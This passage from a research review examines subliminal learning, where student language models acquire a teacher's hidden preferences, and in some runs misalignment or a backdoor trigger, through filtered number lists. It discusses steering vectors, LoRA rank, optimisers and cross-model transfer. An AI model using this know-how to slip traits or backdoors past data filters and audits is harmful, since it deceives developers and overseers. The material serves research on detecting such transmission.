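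In this example, the vector's effect on "cat" is semantic, and its effects on the digits are accidents of the model. Filtering removes any text that shows the semantic effect, but the accidental effects remain and are enough to identify the vector. A student that learns the vector gets both effects. In another model, the first list might respond to the first number with the opposite sign. A student built on that model would learn (−1, 1) from the same data, and its preference for cats wouldn't change. Blank and colleagues use this to explain why transfer between different models usually fails.

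They also measured how much of the prompt's influence on the numbers the teacher vector captures. Without a system prompt, the reference model's loss on the cat-lover's numbers was 0.727 per token. The cat-loving prompt lowered the loss by 0.141. Adding the teacher vector at half strength, only where the reply begins, lowered it by 0.045, or 32% as much as the prompt did. This intervention therefore doesn't reproduce most of the prompt's effect on the numbers, even though removing the teacher vector stops nearly all the transfer.

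Hadley and Gultepe looked for evidence that the link between trait and numbers is accidental. They reasoned that random noise in the weights should weaken a meaningful link but create more accidental ones. They added noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard deviation of 10% and 15% of each weight table's own, and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Averaged over ten seeds, the rise in preference for the teacher's animal became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This fits the accidental account, but noise might also make a model less certain about its next number, so that the prompt changes more of its choices whether or not the link is accidental.

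### Predicting which traits transfer

If the vector carries the trait, a preference for an animal shouldn't transfer when that animal's vector doesn't steer the model. Blank and colleagues extracted teacher vectors for 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, added each to the untrained model and counted how often it named the animal. Very strong steering makes a model answer every question with the same animal, even when asked for its least favourite. So in tests on two further models, they counted only steering strengths at which such wrong answers stayed below 10%.

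In Qwen, the steering results and the students' preferences after ordinary number training had a rank correlation of 0.752. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model output the animal's name, and none of these four preferences transferred. The peacock vector steered well, but the preference didn't transfer after two passes over the data. After ten passes, it transferred at about the rate the steering results had predicted. Steering predicts these differences between animals more directly than overlapping output rows or shared starting weights do.

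Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, extended the comparison to related traits. For 30 colours, they measured how training on each teacher's outputs changed the student's log-probability for every colour, and did the same for cities, animals and trees. They then added each teacher's prompt vector to the untrained model and measured how the same log-probabilities changed. After they removed the average effect of each teacher and each answer, the two sets of changes correlated at 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve settings.

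In 75% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. An emerald-loving teacher, for example, could raise "green" more than "emerald". A direction for emerald that also points towards green would explain this. But similarity between the teachers' number probabilities also predicted the changes, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.72. Two prompts that shift the activations in similar ways will tend to shift the number probabilities in similar ways, so these correlations can't show whether the activations or the number probabilities cause the transfer.

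Tang and colleagues found that steerability also predicted transfer in Pythia-160M, but they could no longer detect a link after controlling for the strength of the teacher's own preference. Teachers that named their animal with higher probability both had vectors that steered better and passed on more of the preference.

This weakens the case for steerability as a predictor, because a teacher's preference is easier to measure. The vector could still carry the trait, since a stronger preference might increase transfer by producing a more effective vector. In that case, controlling for the preference would hide the vector's contribution. Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned their teachers, whose preferences varied in strength, while the other study used a system prompt. A system prompt presumably makes a teacher name its animal nearly every time, whichever animal it is, so the teacher's preference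 may not explain why cats transfer in Qwen and giraffes don't.

### Teachers steered on purpose

A system prompt changes many things at once, so it is hard to trace what the student inherits from it. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) replaced the prompt with a vector trained to make the model produce a target word or phrase. They added this vector to the teacher's residual stream at every token and across a band of layers while the teacher wrote numbers. Of the four models they tested, only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed on animal preferences to a meaningful degree when prompted, but steering produced stronger transfer than prompting in all four.

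They then measured how fine-tuning had shifted the student's activations on animal questions, number requests and unrelated questions, such as how to defrost a freezer. The average shift pointed along the teacher's vector. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations instead of adding it, the student's shift generally reversed. When they steered the teacher from a later layer onwards, the student's shift also aligned most closely with the vector at a later layer. A general side effect of training on numbers would not change with the teacher's vector in this way.

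The numbers also contained enough information to reconstruct the vector. Morgulis and Hewitt froze the reference model and trained a new vector to predict the steered teacher's numbers, without using the original vector. The new vector had a high cosine similarity to the original. The method failed for prompted teachers.

Hadley and Gultepe found a similar difference between students of steered teachers and students of prompted teachers. The activations of students of steered teachers shifted along the teacher's vector, most sharply at the layer where they had steered the teacher. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak at any layer, although they picked up the preference at least as well. The researchers also passed each student's average shift through the output head to see which words it promoted. These included "Cats" and "Eagles" for students of steered teachers, and "loneliness"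 and "Question" for students of prompted teachers. Their attempt to train a single steering vector on a prompted teacher's numbers also failed.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a prompt acts much like a vector, partly because the two groups measured different things. Hadley and Gultepe built their cat vector from requests to describe cats, minus the average over 55 animals, so it represents cats as a topic. Blank and colleagues used the shift that a cat-loving prompt causes just before the model writes numbers. A prompted student could learn the second vector without resembling the first.

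The failed reconstructions are harder to dismiss. Morgulis and Hewitt added the same trained vector at every token in a band of layers, which is also how they steered their teachers. But a prompt may act like one vector at the start of the reply and like different vectors elsewhere. Training a vector only at the start of the reply, on a prompted teacher's numbers, would test this. If the training also failed to recover the teacher vector, it would be hard to maintain that the numbers determine that vector.

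### Drift during training

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, followed the student's movement in a different space. They used the vectors $\phi(s)$ with which the log-linear theory represents system prompts. Their trait direction $d$ is the difference between $\phi$ for the trait prompt and the average $\phi$ for several neutral prompts. The drift of a student with weights $\theta$ is then

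$$\delta c(\theta) = \big\langle \phi_\theta(s_{\text{default}}) - \phi_{\theta_0}(s_{\text{default}}),\; d\,\big\rangle,$$

where $s_{\text{default}}$ is the system prompt used in training and testing, and $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights. In practice, they estimated drift from the log-probabilities that the student gave to a fixed set of answers. It therefore describes the student's outputs and doesn't locate a direction in the residual stream.

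They measured each number list's preference gap, which is how much the trait prompt raises the list's log-probability. If gaps cause drift, a training step on a list with a larger gap should move the student further. For single steps, the correlation between gap and movement was only 0.05 to 0.27. They then sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's drift was 0.77 to 0.85.

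Liu and colleagues conclude that weak pushes accumulate. That is plausible, but averaging within groups would strengthen the correlation even if nothing accumulated, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues also found that the system prompts' effects on log-probabilities were not quite one-dimensional. After they removed what the neutral prompts had in common, three dimensions accounted for 73–90% of the variation, depending on the model and trait.

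An experiment that held the drift near zero gives stronger evidence. The training loss included a penalty whenever the drift left a narrow band. In Qwen, the share of answers naming the owl was 30.7% after ordinary training and 1.7% with the penalty, close to the 1.1% before training. When the teacher's prompt made it malicious, the penalty reduced the share of misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4%.

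Drift and behaviour also do not always match. Although the average drift was zero, 6.4% of answers were still misaligned, so some of the trait seems to have been transferred in another way. In Llama, students of a whale-loving teacher drifted clearly towards the trait but named the whale in only 0.6% of answers, barely more than before training. A model can evidently move some way along the trait direction before its answers change.

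### Where in the network the change sits

Schrodi and colleagues show that training one early layer is enough for transfer, and they report that the first word naming the animal has a large effect in the early layers. Blank and colleagues took some of their vectors from later layers, which is compatible with these findings because whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream remains available to all the layers above it.

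Nief and colleagues located the change more precisely by switching LoRA's additions to the weights, called adapters, on for some tokens and off for others. Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", was present throughout the students' fine-tuning. With the adapters on only at the word "Qwen", most of the preference for cats or eagles returned. With the adapters on everywhere except at "Qwen", very little returned.

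Nief and colleagues narrowed the change down further to the feed-forward parts of the first half of the layers. A feed-forward part processes each token separately, whereas attention moves information between tokens. Earlier studies of how models recall facts found that early feed-forward parts add information about a person or thing when the model reads its name. Nief and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning repurposes this process, so that the student stores its new preference as if it were a fact about Qwen.

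The form of the adapters makes this easier to picture. An adapter's update $BA$ can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

$$BA = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^\top.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are unit-length singular vectors, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the size of the piece. The first piece adds $a_1$ to the output in proportion to how much of the input lies along $b_1$, so it is in effect a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. If $b_1$ matches the model's representation of "Qwen", the piece adds $a_1$ when the model processes that word and adds little elsewhere.

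At ranks below 64, the first piece alone recovered most of the preference whenever transfer had occurred. The singular values show no sharp drop after the first, so the remaining pieces aren't negligible in size, but they contribute little to the trait. Because each weight table has its own adapter, the result suggests one main direction per table but doesn't by itself show that a single vector serves the whole network.

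Nief and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to test whether the signal depends on the word "Qwen" once it exists. They copied the outputs of the early feed-forward layers from a student with its adapters on and the Qwen prompt into the reference model, which had no adapters and a prompt that called it ChatGPT. The preference appeared when they pasted the outputs at many different positions in the text, but not when they pasted them at the last token before the reply. The signal therefore has to enter early enough for attention to carry it to the reply.

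A change at one word may look like a constant vector because the default prompt is the same in every training conversation. A vector added at "Qwen" is therefore always present, and attention can carry it to later tokens. Blank and colleagues used the same neutral prompt when they compared the student with the reference model, so they would see roughly the same shift on every request.

### Why a different system prompt can hide the trait

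If the switch responds to a word in the system prompt, replacing that prompt should turn the trait off. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned each student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using one of three system prompts, then tested each student with all three. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the wolf at LoRA rank 32. The rate before training was 8.9%.

| Prompt in fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
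|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

In each column, the student trained with the same prompt scored highest. The student trained with the Qwen prompt scored 19.9% under the ChatGPT prompt, but this may not be partial transfer, since the student trained with an empty prompt scored almost the same. The ChatGPT prompt itself probably makes the model more likely to name wolves, so each test prompt needs its own baseline.

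The patching experiment helps explain the failures under a new prompt. The reference model could express the preference under the ChatGPT prompt once it received the right activations, so that prompt doesn't block the trait. More likely, the student's adapters don't produce the signal because the word they respond to is missing. Anyone who tests a student only with a prompt other than the training prompt could wrongly conclude that nothing transferred.

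The exact position of the prompt matters less. Nief and colleagues trained students with the Qwen text as a system prompt, then moved it into the user's message for the test. The preference for owls reached 57.9% at its best rank, compared with 21.4% when the text stayed in place.

Using the same prompt in training and testing isn't always enough for a preference to transfer. With the ChatGPT prompt in both, the preference for wolves was nearly total, but the preferences for owls and cats didn't transfer. Nief and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger when the prompt names an entity such as Qwen or Claude. Their results for wolves fit this, since a prompt of meaningless sentences about ceiling fans and carburettors produced almost no transfer. But for eagles, the same meaningless prompt reached 46.2% at its best rank, while a prompt naming Claude reached only 14.9%. A named entity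 may be a convenient place to store the signal, but the signal can clearly be stored elsewhere too.

Transfer can occur even with an empty system prompt. Then the only text shared by every training and test conversation is the chat template, the markers that show where each turn begins and ends. Switching the adapters on only at these markers restored the preference, but switching them on everywhere else did not. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested students without the template, the preference disappeared.

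## Whether the effect depends on the training recipe

Nief and colleagues call subliminal transfer a fragile artefact because it depends on the system prompt and on LoRA. In June 2026 they reported that transfer rose and then fell as LoRA rank increased, that the rank that produced the most transfer differed from animal to animal, and that nothing transferred when they fine-tuned all the weights. If they are right, a developer can avoid the problem by not using LoRA. In November Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a learning rate tuned for each rank and got a curve with a different shape.

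### One learning rate for every rank

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number lists for three epochs, with a learning rate of 0.0002 at every rank. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 15.4 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
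| Owl | 1.3 | 0.6 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.2 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 10.3 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 6.5 |

They guess that the best rank depends on how certain the models are at divergence tokens. If teacher and student are each nearly sure of a different digit, a low-rank change may be enough to encode the difference. If both spread their probability over several digits, the student may need a higher rank. In line with this, the preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, and the preference for eagles when it sampled more randomly. They leave measuring those certainties to later work.

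Several students named the animal less often than the untrained model did. For the wolf student at rank 1, the rate fell from 8.9% to 1.2%. Training on numbers evidently changes these answers for reasons unrelated to the teacher's trait, so a control student at each rank would have been a better baseline than the untrained model.

The bigger problem is the shared learning rate. A LoRA update $BA$ is a sum of $r$ pieces, and Nief and colleagues set $\alpha = r$, which leaves the sum unscaled. In the standard set-up $B$ starts at zero, and Adam's first step moves each of its entries by about the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. The loss $L$ then changes by

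$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial B_{ij}}\right|,$$

where $d$ is the number of rows in $B$. At rank 256 the sum has 256 times as many terms as at rank 1, so the same learning rate gives the larger adapter a far bigger push. The left side of the hump may show only that the small adapters had hardly trained.

Feng and colleagues first reproduced the hump at the shared rate, then tuned the rate separately for each rank. The hump disappeared, and transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, the rank-1 student named the cat in 87% of its answers and the fully fine-tuned student in 3%. Transfer also declined with rank for owls, dogs and dolphins, although Nief and colleagues had found no transfer for dolphins.

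At rank 1, preferences for frogs and rabbits also transferred strongly within a narrow range of learning rates. Blank and colleagues had found that neither animal's vector steered the model in their tests, so a failure to steer doesn't reliably show that a preference can't transfer under another recipe.

Undertraining doesn't fully explain the weak transfer at low ranks, though. When Nief and colleagues used the ChatGPT system prompt for both training and testing, the wolf preference reached 61.0% at rank 2 with the same learning rate of 0.0002, compared with 1.0% under the default prompt. Even allowing for the higher baseline under the ChatGPT prompt, a small adapter could clearly learn the preference at that learning rate.

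The correction is also biased towards transfer. For each rank, Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate at which the student expressed the trait most, after excluding students that wrote incoherent text. That measures how much can transfer. A developer would more likely choose the rate with the lowest loss on lists held out from training. When Feng and colleagues chose the rate this way, transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins, but owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank, because those rates were too small to pass on the trait.

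### Penalties and more examples

A low rank limits how the student can change. If this is why a low rank strengthens transfer, other limits should strengthen it too. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding weight penalties to large adapters. After each update, an L2 penalty shrinks every entry of $A$ and $B$ by a small percentage, while an L1 penalty reduces the size of every entry by a fixed amount and sets the smallest entries to zero.

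With 10,000 lists and no penalty, a rank-128 student never named the cat. It did so in 78% of answers with an L2 penalty and 80% with an L1 penalty, compared with 62% for an unpenalised rank-8 student. At rank 256, the figures were 79% with L2 and 71% with L1. The researchers tried three strengths of each penalty and reported the best, so these figures are also best cases rather than typical results.

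Training on more data also strengthened the transfer. With 10,000 lists, students at rank 32 and above barely acquired the preference for cats. With 500,000, students at every rank acquired it about equally well, and so did a fully fine-tuned student. A fully fine-tuned owl student reached 86% after a million lists, and a dog student needed the full million to acquire its preference.

A larger dataset also means more updates, so to separate the two, Feng and colleagues trained students for 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists. The students memorised the lists within a few passes, and their preference for cats kept rising slowly. But at the higher ranks, variety mattered more than the number of updates, since these 400,000 presentations raised the preference less than two passes over 25,800 different lists did (51,600 presentations).

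These results refute the literal claim that subliminal transfer is a LoRA artefact. Transfer doesn't require a low-rank change either, since the fully fine-tuned owl student's weight changes had an effective rank of roughly 1,900 per matrix, by a standard measure.

Feng and colleagues found milder versions of the pattern outside the number experiment. In phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference for something such as Catholicism answers ordinary instructions, and filters remove every answer that refers to it. Students based on Gemma 3 4B named Catholicism in 53% of their answers to test questions when trained at rank 2, 26% at rank 256 and 14% after full fine-tuning. An L2 penalty raised the share to 52% at rank 256 but only to 21% with full fine-tuning.

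The second test used preference pairs chosen by logit-linear selection. The training method has a setting, $\beta$, and higher values keep the student closer to the reference model. Raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened transfer, but raising it to 0.64 reversed some or all of that gain, evidently because too tight a limit prevents the student from learning the trait.

### Why a constrained student picks up the trait

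A student can learn the teacher's lists by memorising each one or by making a single general change, such as behaving as if it loved cats, that makes all of them more likely. Memorising requires more change with every new list, while the general change stays the same size. Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints and varied data both favour the simpler, general change, and that this change carries the trait.

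A small calculation shows how this could work. Let $u$ be a shared change that affects every list, and let $m_i$ be a memorised correction for list $i$. Fitting each of $n$ lists requires $u + m_i = 1$. Suppose training finds the solution with the lowest total cost,

$$u^2 + \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad u = \frac{n}{n+c}.$$

The number $c$ is larger for a student that memorises more easily. If $c$ is 10, then 90 lists bring the shared change to 0.9. If $c$ is 1,000, the same 90 lists bring it to 0.08, and reaching 0.9 takes 9,000. Showing the student an old list again adds no new $m_i$, so the shared change stays the same. If high-rank students have a larger $c$, this matches the finding that they need more lists and that repeating old lists is a poor substitute for new ones. But nobody has measured anything like $c$ in a real student, so the calculation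 only illustrates the idea.

The penalty results support this reading less than they first appear to. Among all the ways to write an update as $BA$, the smallest possible sum of squared entries in $A$ and $B$ is twice the sum of the update's singular values, so an L2 penalty on $A$ and $B$ favours updates with few directions. At rank 128 this penalty cut the effective rank from about 37 to 1.4, so it may have worked by turning a large adapter into a small one. In full fine-tuning, an L2 penalty on the distance from the starting weights does not favour few directions, which may be why it helped so little in phantom transfer. The L1 results fit this explanation less well, because those students kept effective ranks of 21 and 45.

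"Simple" also needs a definition that doesn't rely on whether the trait transferred. Feng and colleagues began to address this with the digit experiment, where a student needs enough directions to tell ten digits apart. Given enough noise images, accuracy rose with the student's rank up to about 16 and then levelled off. When they restricted the teacher's change to rank 1, the student's accuracy was flat at low ranks and fell at high ones, as in the language models.

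A backdoor showed a similar pattern. It was a hidden rule that made the teacher answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. It transferred best when the student's rank was 3 to 8 and not at all under full fine-tuning. This fits the idea that the best rank is the number of directions the trait needs. However, the only backdoor teacher was itself a rank-8 adapter, so the student's best rank may reflect the teacher's.

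### Which optimisers work

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, whereas Adam's step is roughly $-\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$, where $m$ and $v$ are running averages of the gradient and of its square. If one weight's gradient is consistently a thousand times larger than another's, that weight moves a thousand times as far as the other under SGD, but about the same distance under Adam.

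Blank and colleagues got no transfer with SGD, even at a similar training loss. They attribute this to a small group of LoRA weights with very large gradients. The data push the student only weakly towards the teacher's vector, and under SGD the changes in those few weights overwhelm that push.

To test this, they ran Adam for one epoch, recorded the factor by which it scaled each weight's step, and froze those factors. They then trained a new student with SGD and the frozen factors. In a reduced version, they kept individual factors only for the tenth of weights with the lowest factors, which had the largest gradients, and gave all other weights one common factor. The preference transferred even when they didn't train that tenth at all. Limiting the steps of the weights with the largest gradients is therefore enough for transfer, without an optimiser that adapts as training proceeds or a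 separate step size for each weight.

Other groups have obtained transfer with SGD without holding anything back. Nief and colleagues report that SGD worked about as well as Adam on their 10,000 lists, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with the same settings. Feng and colleagues had mixed results at rank 8, using a learning rate of 3 for SGD, 15,000 times their rate for Adam. After 4,500 updates, SGD had passed on the preference for cats from 100,000 different lists but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times, while Adam succeeded on the repeated lists. SGD's failure at 10,000 lists agrees with Blank and colleagues' result, but Nief and colleagues' success at that size remains unexplained. Morgulis and Hewitt also obtained transfer with SGD, from steered teachers.

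The outlier explanation could still be correct despite these successes. With a high enough learning rate and enough varied data, the outlying weights might settle early, after which their gradients would shrink and the remaining weights could catch up. Tracking the two groups of weights separately during a successful SGD run would show whether this happens.

Tang and colleagues compared optimisers in Pythia-160M, using teachers fine-tuned to prefer dogs or lions. With LoRA, the preferences transferred at least as well under SGD as under Adam, though SGD used a learning rate several hundred times higher. With full fine-tuning, the preferences transferred under SGD, more weakly than with LoRA, but did not transfer under Adam at any of eight learning rates. This is the reverse of what Blank and colleagues would predict.

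One possible reason is that Adam gives every weight a step of similar size, which in full fine-tuning spreads the change across the whole weight matrix. SGD concentrates the change where gradients are large, which may itself act as a constraint. Comparing the effective rank of Adam and SGD updates would test this explanation.

In Pythia, students that acquired the preference also became worse at predicting ordinary text, by about 1 to 4 nats per token. This multiplies their perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty) by 3 to 55. A developer would discard most of these students. One of the five fully fine-tuned dog students trained with SGD predicted text no better than a model that uses only the frequency of each token. Damage alone doesn't create the preference, since Adam did at least as much harm at one learning rate without transferring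 it.

Xu traces transfer to a different part of the optimiser, Adam's running average of gradients. In one run with a short burst of teacher data, he attributed 89.9% of the later effect to that average, 10.6% to the weights and −0.5% to the running average of squared gradients. Copying both the weights and the running average of gradients reproduced the later differences almost exactly, while copying only the weights did not.

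This is compatible with Blank and colleagues' finding that the squared gradients are crucial, because the squared gradients determine how far each weight moves even though they hold almost no information about the teacher. The average of gradients does hold such information, but only temporarily. Plain SGD keeps no such average, and in Xu's experiments with it, the teacher's influence went directly into the weights.

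### Differences between the experiments

| Study | Model | Teacher | Lists and passes | LoRA with plain SGD | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted | 10,000 × 3 | Transfer | None |
| Blank and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted | 10,000 × 2 | None | None |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted | 10,000 × 3 up to 1,000,000 × 1 | With 100,000 lists | With 500,000 to 1,000,000 lists |
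| Tang and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Fine-tuned | 10,000 × 20 | Transfer | With SGD only |

Learning rate and the amount of data explain most of the dispute over Qwen. The results in Pythia are harder to compare because several things changed. The model is nearly 50 times smaller, it hasn't had chat training, and its teacher was fine-tuned. With batches of 8, each student model also received 25,000 updates, compared with about 450 in Nief and colleagues' experiments.

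Whether the teacher is steered or prompted also matters. Morgulis and Hewitt found that full fine-tuning on only 10,000 lists passes on a preference when the teacher is steered. Feng and colleagues repeated this and found roughly equal transfer at every LoRA rank from 1 to 256. Transfer under full fine-tuning was weaker for owls and cats and about as strong for dogs. Blank and colleagues also saw some transfer from steered teachers under full fine-tuning. A steering vector added at every token probably affects each list more strongly than a prompt does, so the student needs fewer lists to acquire the preference.

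Chance accounts for some of the smaller differences. When Blank and colleagues repeated their cat experiment with six seeds, the average was 67.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.0% to 86.4%. Nief and colleagues found that most of the variation came from which lists the teacher generated, and many of Feng and colleagues' results come from a single seed. A 15-point gap between two ranks is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but the gap between 87% and 3% is too large to dismiss as chance.

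Some studies may also have missed transfer because of how they measured it. Zhao and Zhong compared log-probabilities instead of counting answers, and found that transfer favoured answers related to the teacher's trait in all 30 of their conditions. These included Llama 3.1 8B, in which Nief and colleagues had found almost no transfer by counting answers. All of Zhao and Zhong's students were trained with rank-8 LoRA. Taking the same measurement on fully fine-tuned students would show whether training on 10,000 lists has no effect or one too weak to change the answers.

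### What is left of the artefact claim

A narrower version of the claim is still well supported. All four groups in the table found no transfer under full fine-tuning with Adam on 10,000 to 25,800 lists unless the teacher was steered. The finding that transfer depends on the system prompt also stands, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt used in training. Their successful full fine-tuning runs used learning rates chosen for transfer, so it isn't known how often an ordinary training run on a million lists would pass on a preference.

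Dependence on the training recipe does not make the effect harmless. LoRA, weight penalties and large datasets are common in practice. Feng and colleagues point out that the same data can pass on almost nothing under one recipe and a strong preference under another. An audit that trains one test student can therefore miss a trait that the developer's recipe would pass on.

The most useful next experiment would be to fully fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 lists from a prompted teacher, with a penalty on the sum of each update's singular values. The penalty would favour low-rank updates, as a small adapter does, without using an adapter. Researchers would choose the learning rate by held-out loss and train a control student for every setting. If the preference for cats returned, the low-rank constraint would be the cause, and LoRA would be only the most common way to impose it. If it didn't,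 Nief and colleagues would be right that something about the adapters themselves produces the effect at this scale.

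## How alike the two models must be

Nearly every student in the dispute over LoRA started from the same reference model as its teacher. Cloud and colleagues had concluded that a shared starting model was essential, because preferences did not reliably pass between different models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a preference for owls that failed to pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

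Cloud and colleagues already reported one exception in a figure caption in *Subliminal learning*. Preferences passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights).

Every account of the mechanism can explain the failures. Two require shared starting weights or shared output heads, which different models don't have. If Zur and colleagues are right, "owl" is entangled with different numbers in different models, and if Blank and colleagues are right, a trait's steering vector affects each model's numbers differently. All four accounts would also allow transfer between models that share a checkpoint, so neither the failures nor the GPT exception favours one account over the others.

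Blank and colleagues tested their own explanation without training a student. They extracted steering vectors for four animals and six emotions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and vectors for the same ten traits from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They then checked whether a model predicts trait-influenced text better when steered with its own vector for that trait. With $L_0$ for the loss per token without steering and $L_v$ for the loss with it, the score is

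$$\frac{L_0 - L_v}{L_0}.$$

A fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.76, for example, scores 5%. The vectors reliably helped each model predict its own completions, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, as expected if those numbers reflect quirks specific to Qwen.

OLMo's vectors also had no effect on its predictions of Qwen's unfiltered prose, which is a problem for the explanation. A vector for happiness should have some effects that all models share, so it should help OLMo predict happy text regardless of who wrote it. Perhaps a loss averaged over every token is too coarse to show this, but then it may also be unreliable for the numbers. For two closely related models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, steering helped in every combination, as expected.

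### Changing one ingredient at a time

Qwen and OLMo differ in almost every way, so if a trait fails to transfer between them, we can't tell which difference matters. Tang and colleagues instead used families of small models whose developers had varied these factors separately.

The PolyPythia collection contains versions of Pythia-160M that started pretraining from the same random weights but read the data in a different order, and versions that differ in both starting weights and data order. It was also meant to include versions with new starting weights and the original data order, but Tang and colleagues found that the released ones did not have new starting weights, so they pretrained two themselves. The DataDecide OLMo models have 1B parameters and were pretrained on three different text collections, from matching or different starting weights. To test a difference in size, the researchers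 paired Pythia-160M with Pythia-410M. The two cannot share weights because Pythia-410M has wider layers and a different number of them. To test a difference in architecture, they paired Pythia-160M with OLMo-1B, which splits text into tokens in a similar way.

"Starting weights" here means the random numbers from which pretraining began. The one-step theorem instead requires that the two models have the same weights when fine-tuning begins. Only the same-model pairs meet this condition. Models that share a random start but see the pretraining data in different orders have different weights by the end of pretraining, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

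As in their frequency tests, the researchers scored each student by the probability it gave to its teacher's animal. For each pair of models, they trained students under many combinations of teacher recipe and student settings, along with one control student for each set of student settings. They then counted exceedances, which are students that gave the animal a higher probability than every one of the pair's controls did. They chose this count because transfer between different models might appear only under a few recipes, and an average over all recipes could hide it.

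Some students will beat the best control by luck. With ten teachers and 30 sets of student settings, there are 300 students and 30 controls, and about 10 students would beat the best control even if the teacher's preference made no difference. To measure the role of luck, Tang and colleagues grouped the runs by pair and student settings, picked one run in each group at random as the control, and recounted the exceedances, repeating this 20,000 times. For Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students were exceedances, while only 5% of the recounts gave more than 586. No recount reached the real number in any of the ten conditions below.

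| Teacher and student | Exceedances (% of runs) | Median gain among exceedances (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
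| Same model | 86 | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same starting weights, different corpus | 37 | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different starting weights, same corpus | 48 | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Different starting weights and corpus | 37 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Different size or architecture** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18 | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14 | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The last two rows combine both directions. From Pythia to OLMo alone, 15.8% of runs were exceedances, with a median gain of 2.1 points.

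The medians overstate transfer in the weak conditions because they leave out every student that failed to beat the best control. The mix of animals also differs between conditions. When Pythia models shared neither starting weights nor data order, the median was 5.6 points for dogs but less than a point for cats, lions and pigs.

Comparisons limited to dogs, with matched student settings, are more reliable. In these, students built on the same model as their teacher gained on average about 45 points more than students that shared neither the random start nor the data order with their teacher. Students that shared only the random start gained about 7 points more than those that shared neither, and sharing only the data order gave no measurable advantage. In OLMo, sharing the random start gave no detectable advantage. Having the same finished model therefore helps most, and no single ingredient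 of pretraining accounts for much of that benefit.

### What "not necessary" means here

Tang and colleagues found many reliable cases of transfer between different models, and one is enough to refute the claim that transfer requires a shared model. They show that some of the preference gets through under some teacher recipe and some student settings, but a developer who trains one student on another model's numbers shouldn't necessarily expect a noticeable change. In about four out of five runs between Pythia models that shared neither ingredient, the student scored no higher than the highest-scoring control.

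The theorem also still holds, because it does not cover students that start from different weights. Results from the digit students with new random hidden layers had already shown that a partial match can be enough for transfer.

The small gains in OLMo are more convincing than the larger ones in Pythia. Pythia students often needed so much training to show strong transfer from another model that they became worse at predicting ordinary text, while the OLMo students barely got worse at it. The untuned OLMo models gave "elephant" a probability of 2.3–3.5%, so a gain of 2.5 points roughly doubles it, though the student would still name other animals most of the time.

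The gap looks similar in larger models. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen students named the cat in 57–80% of their answers, compared with a few percent for the Llama students. Llama had never named the cat in 1,000 answers before training, but the rise was small and there was no control student, so it is hard to tell how much of it came from the teacher's preference. Schrodi and colleagues also found some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen.

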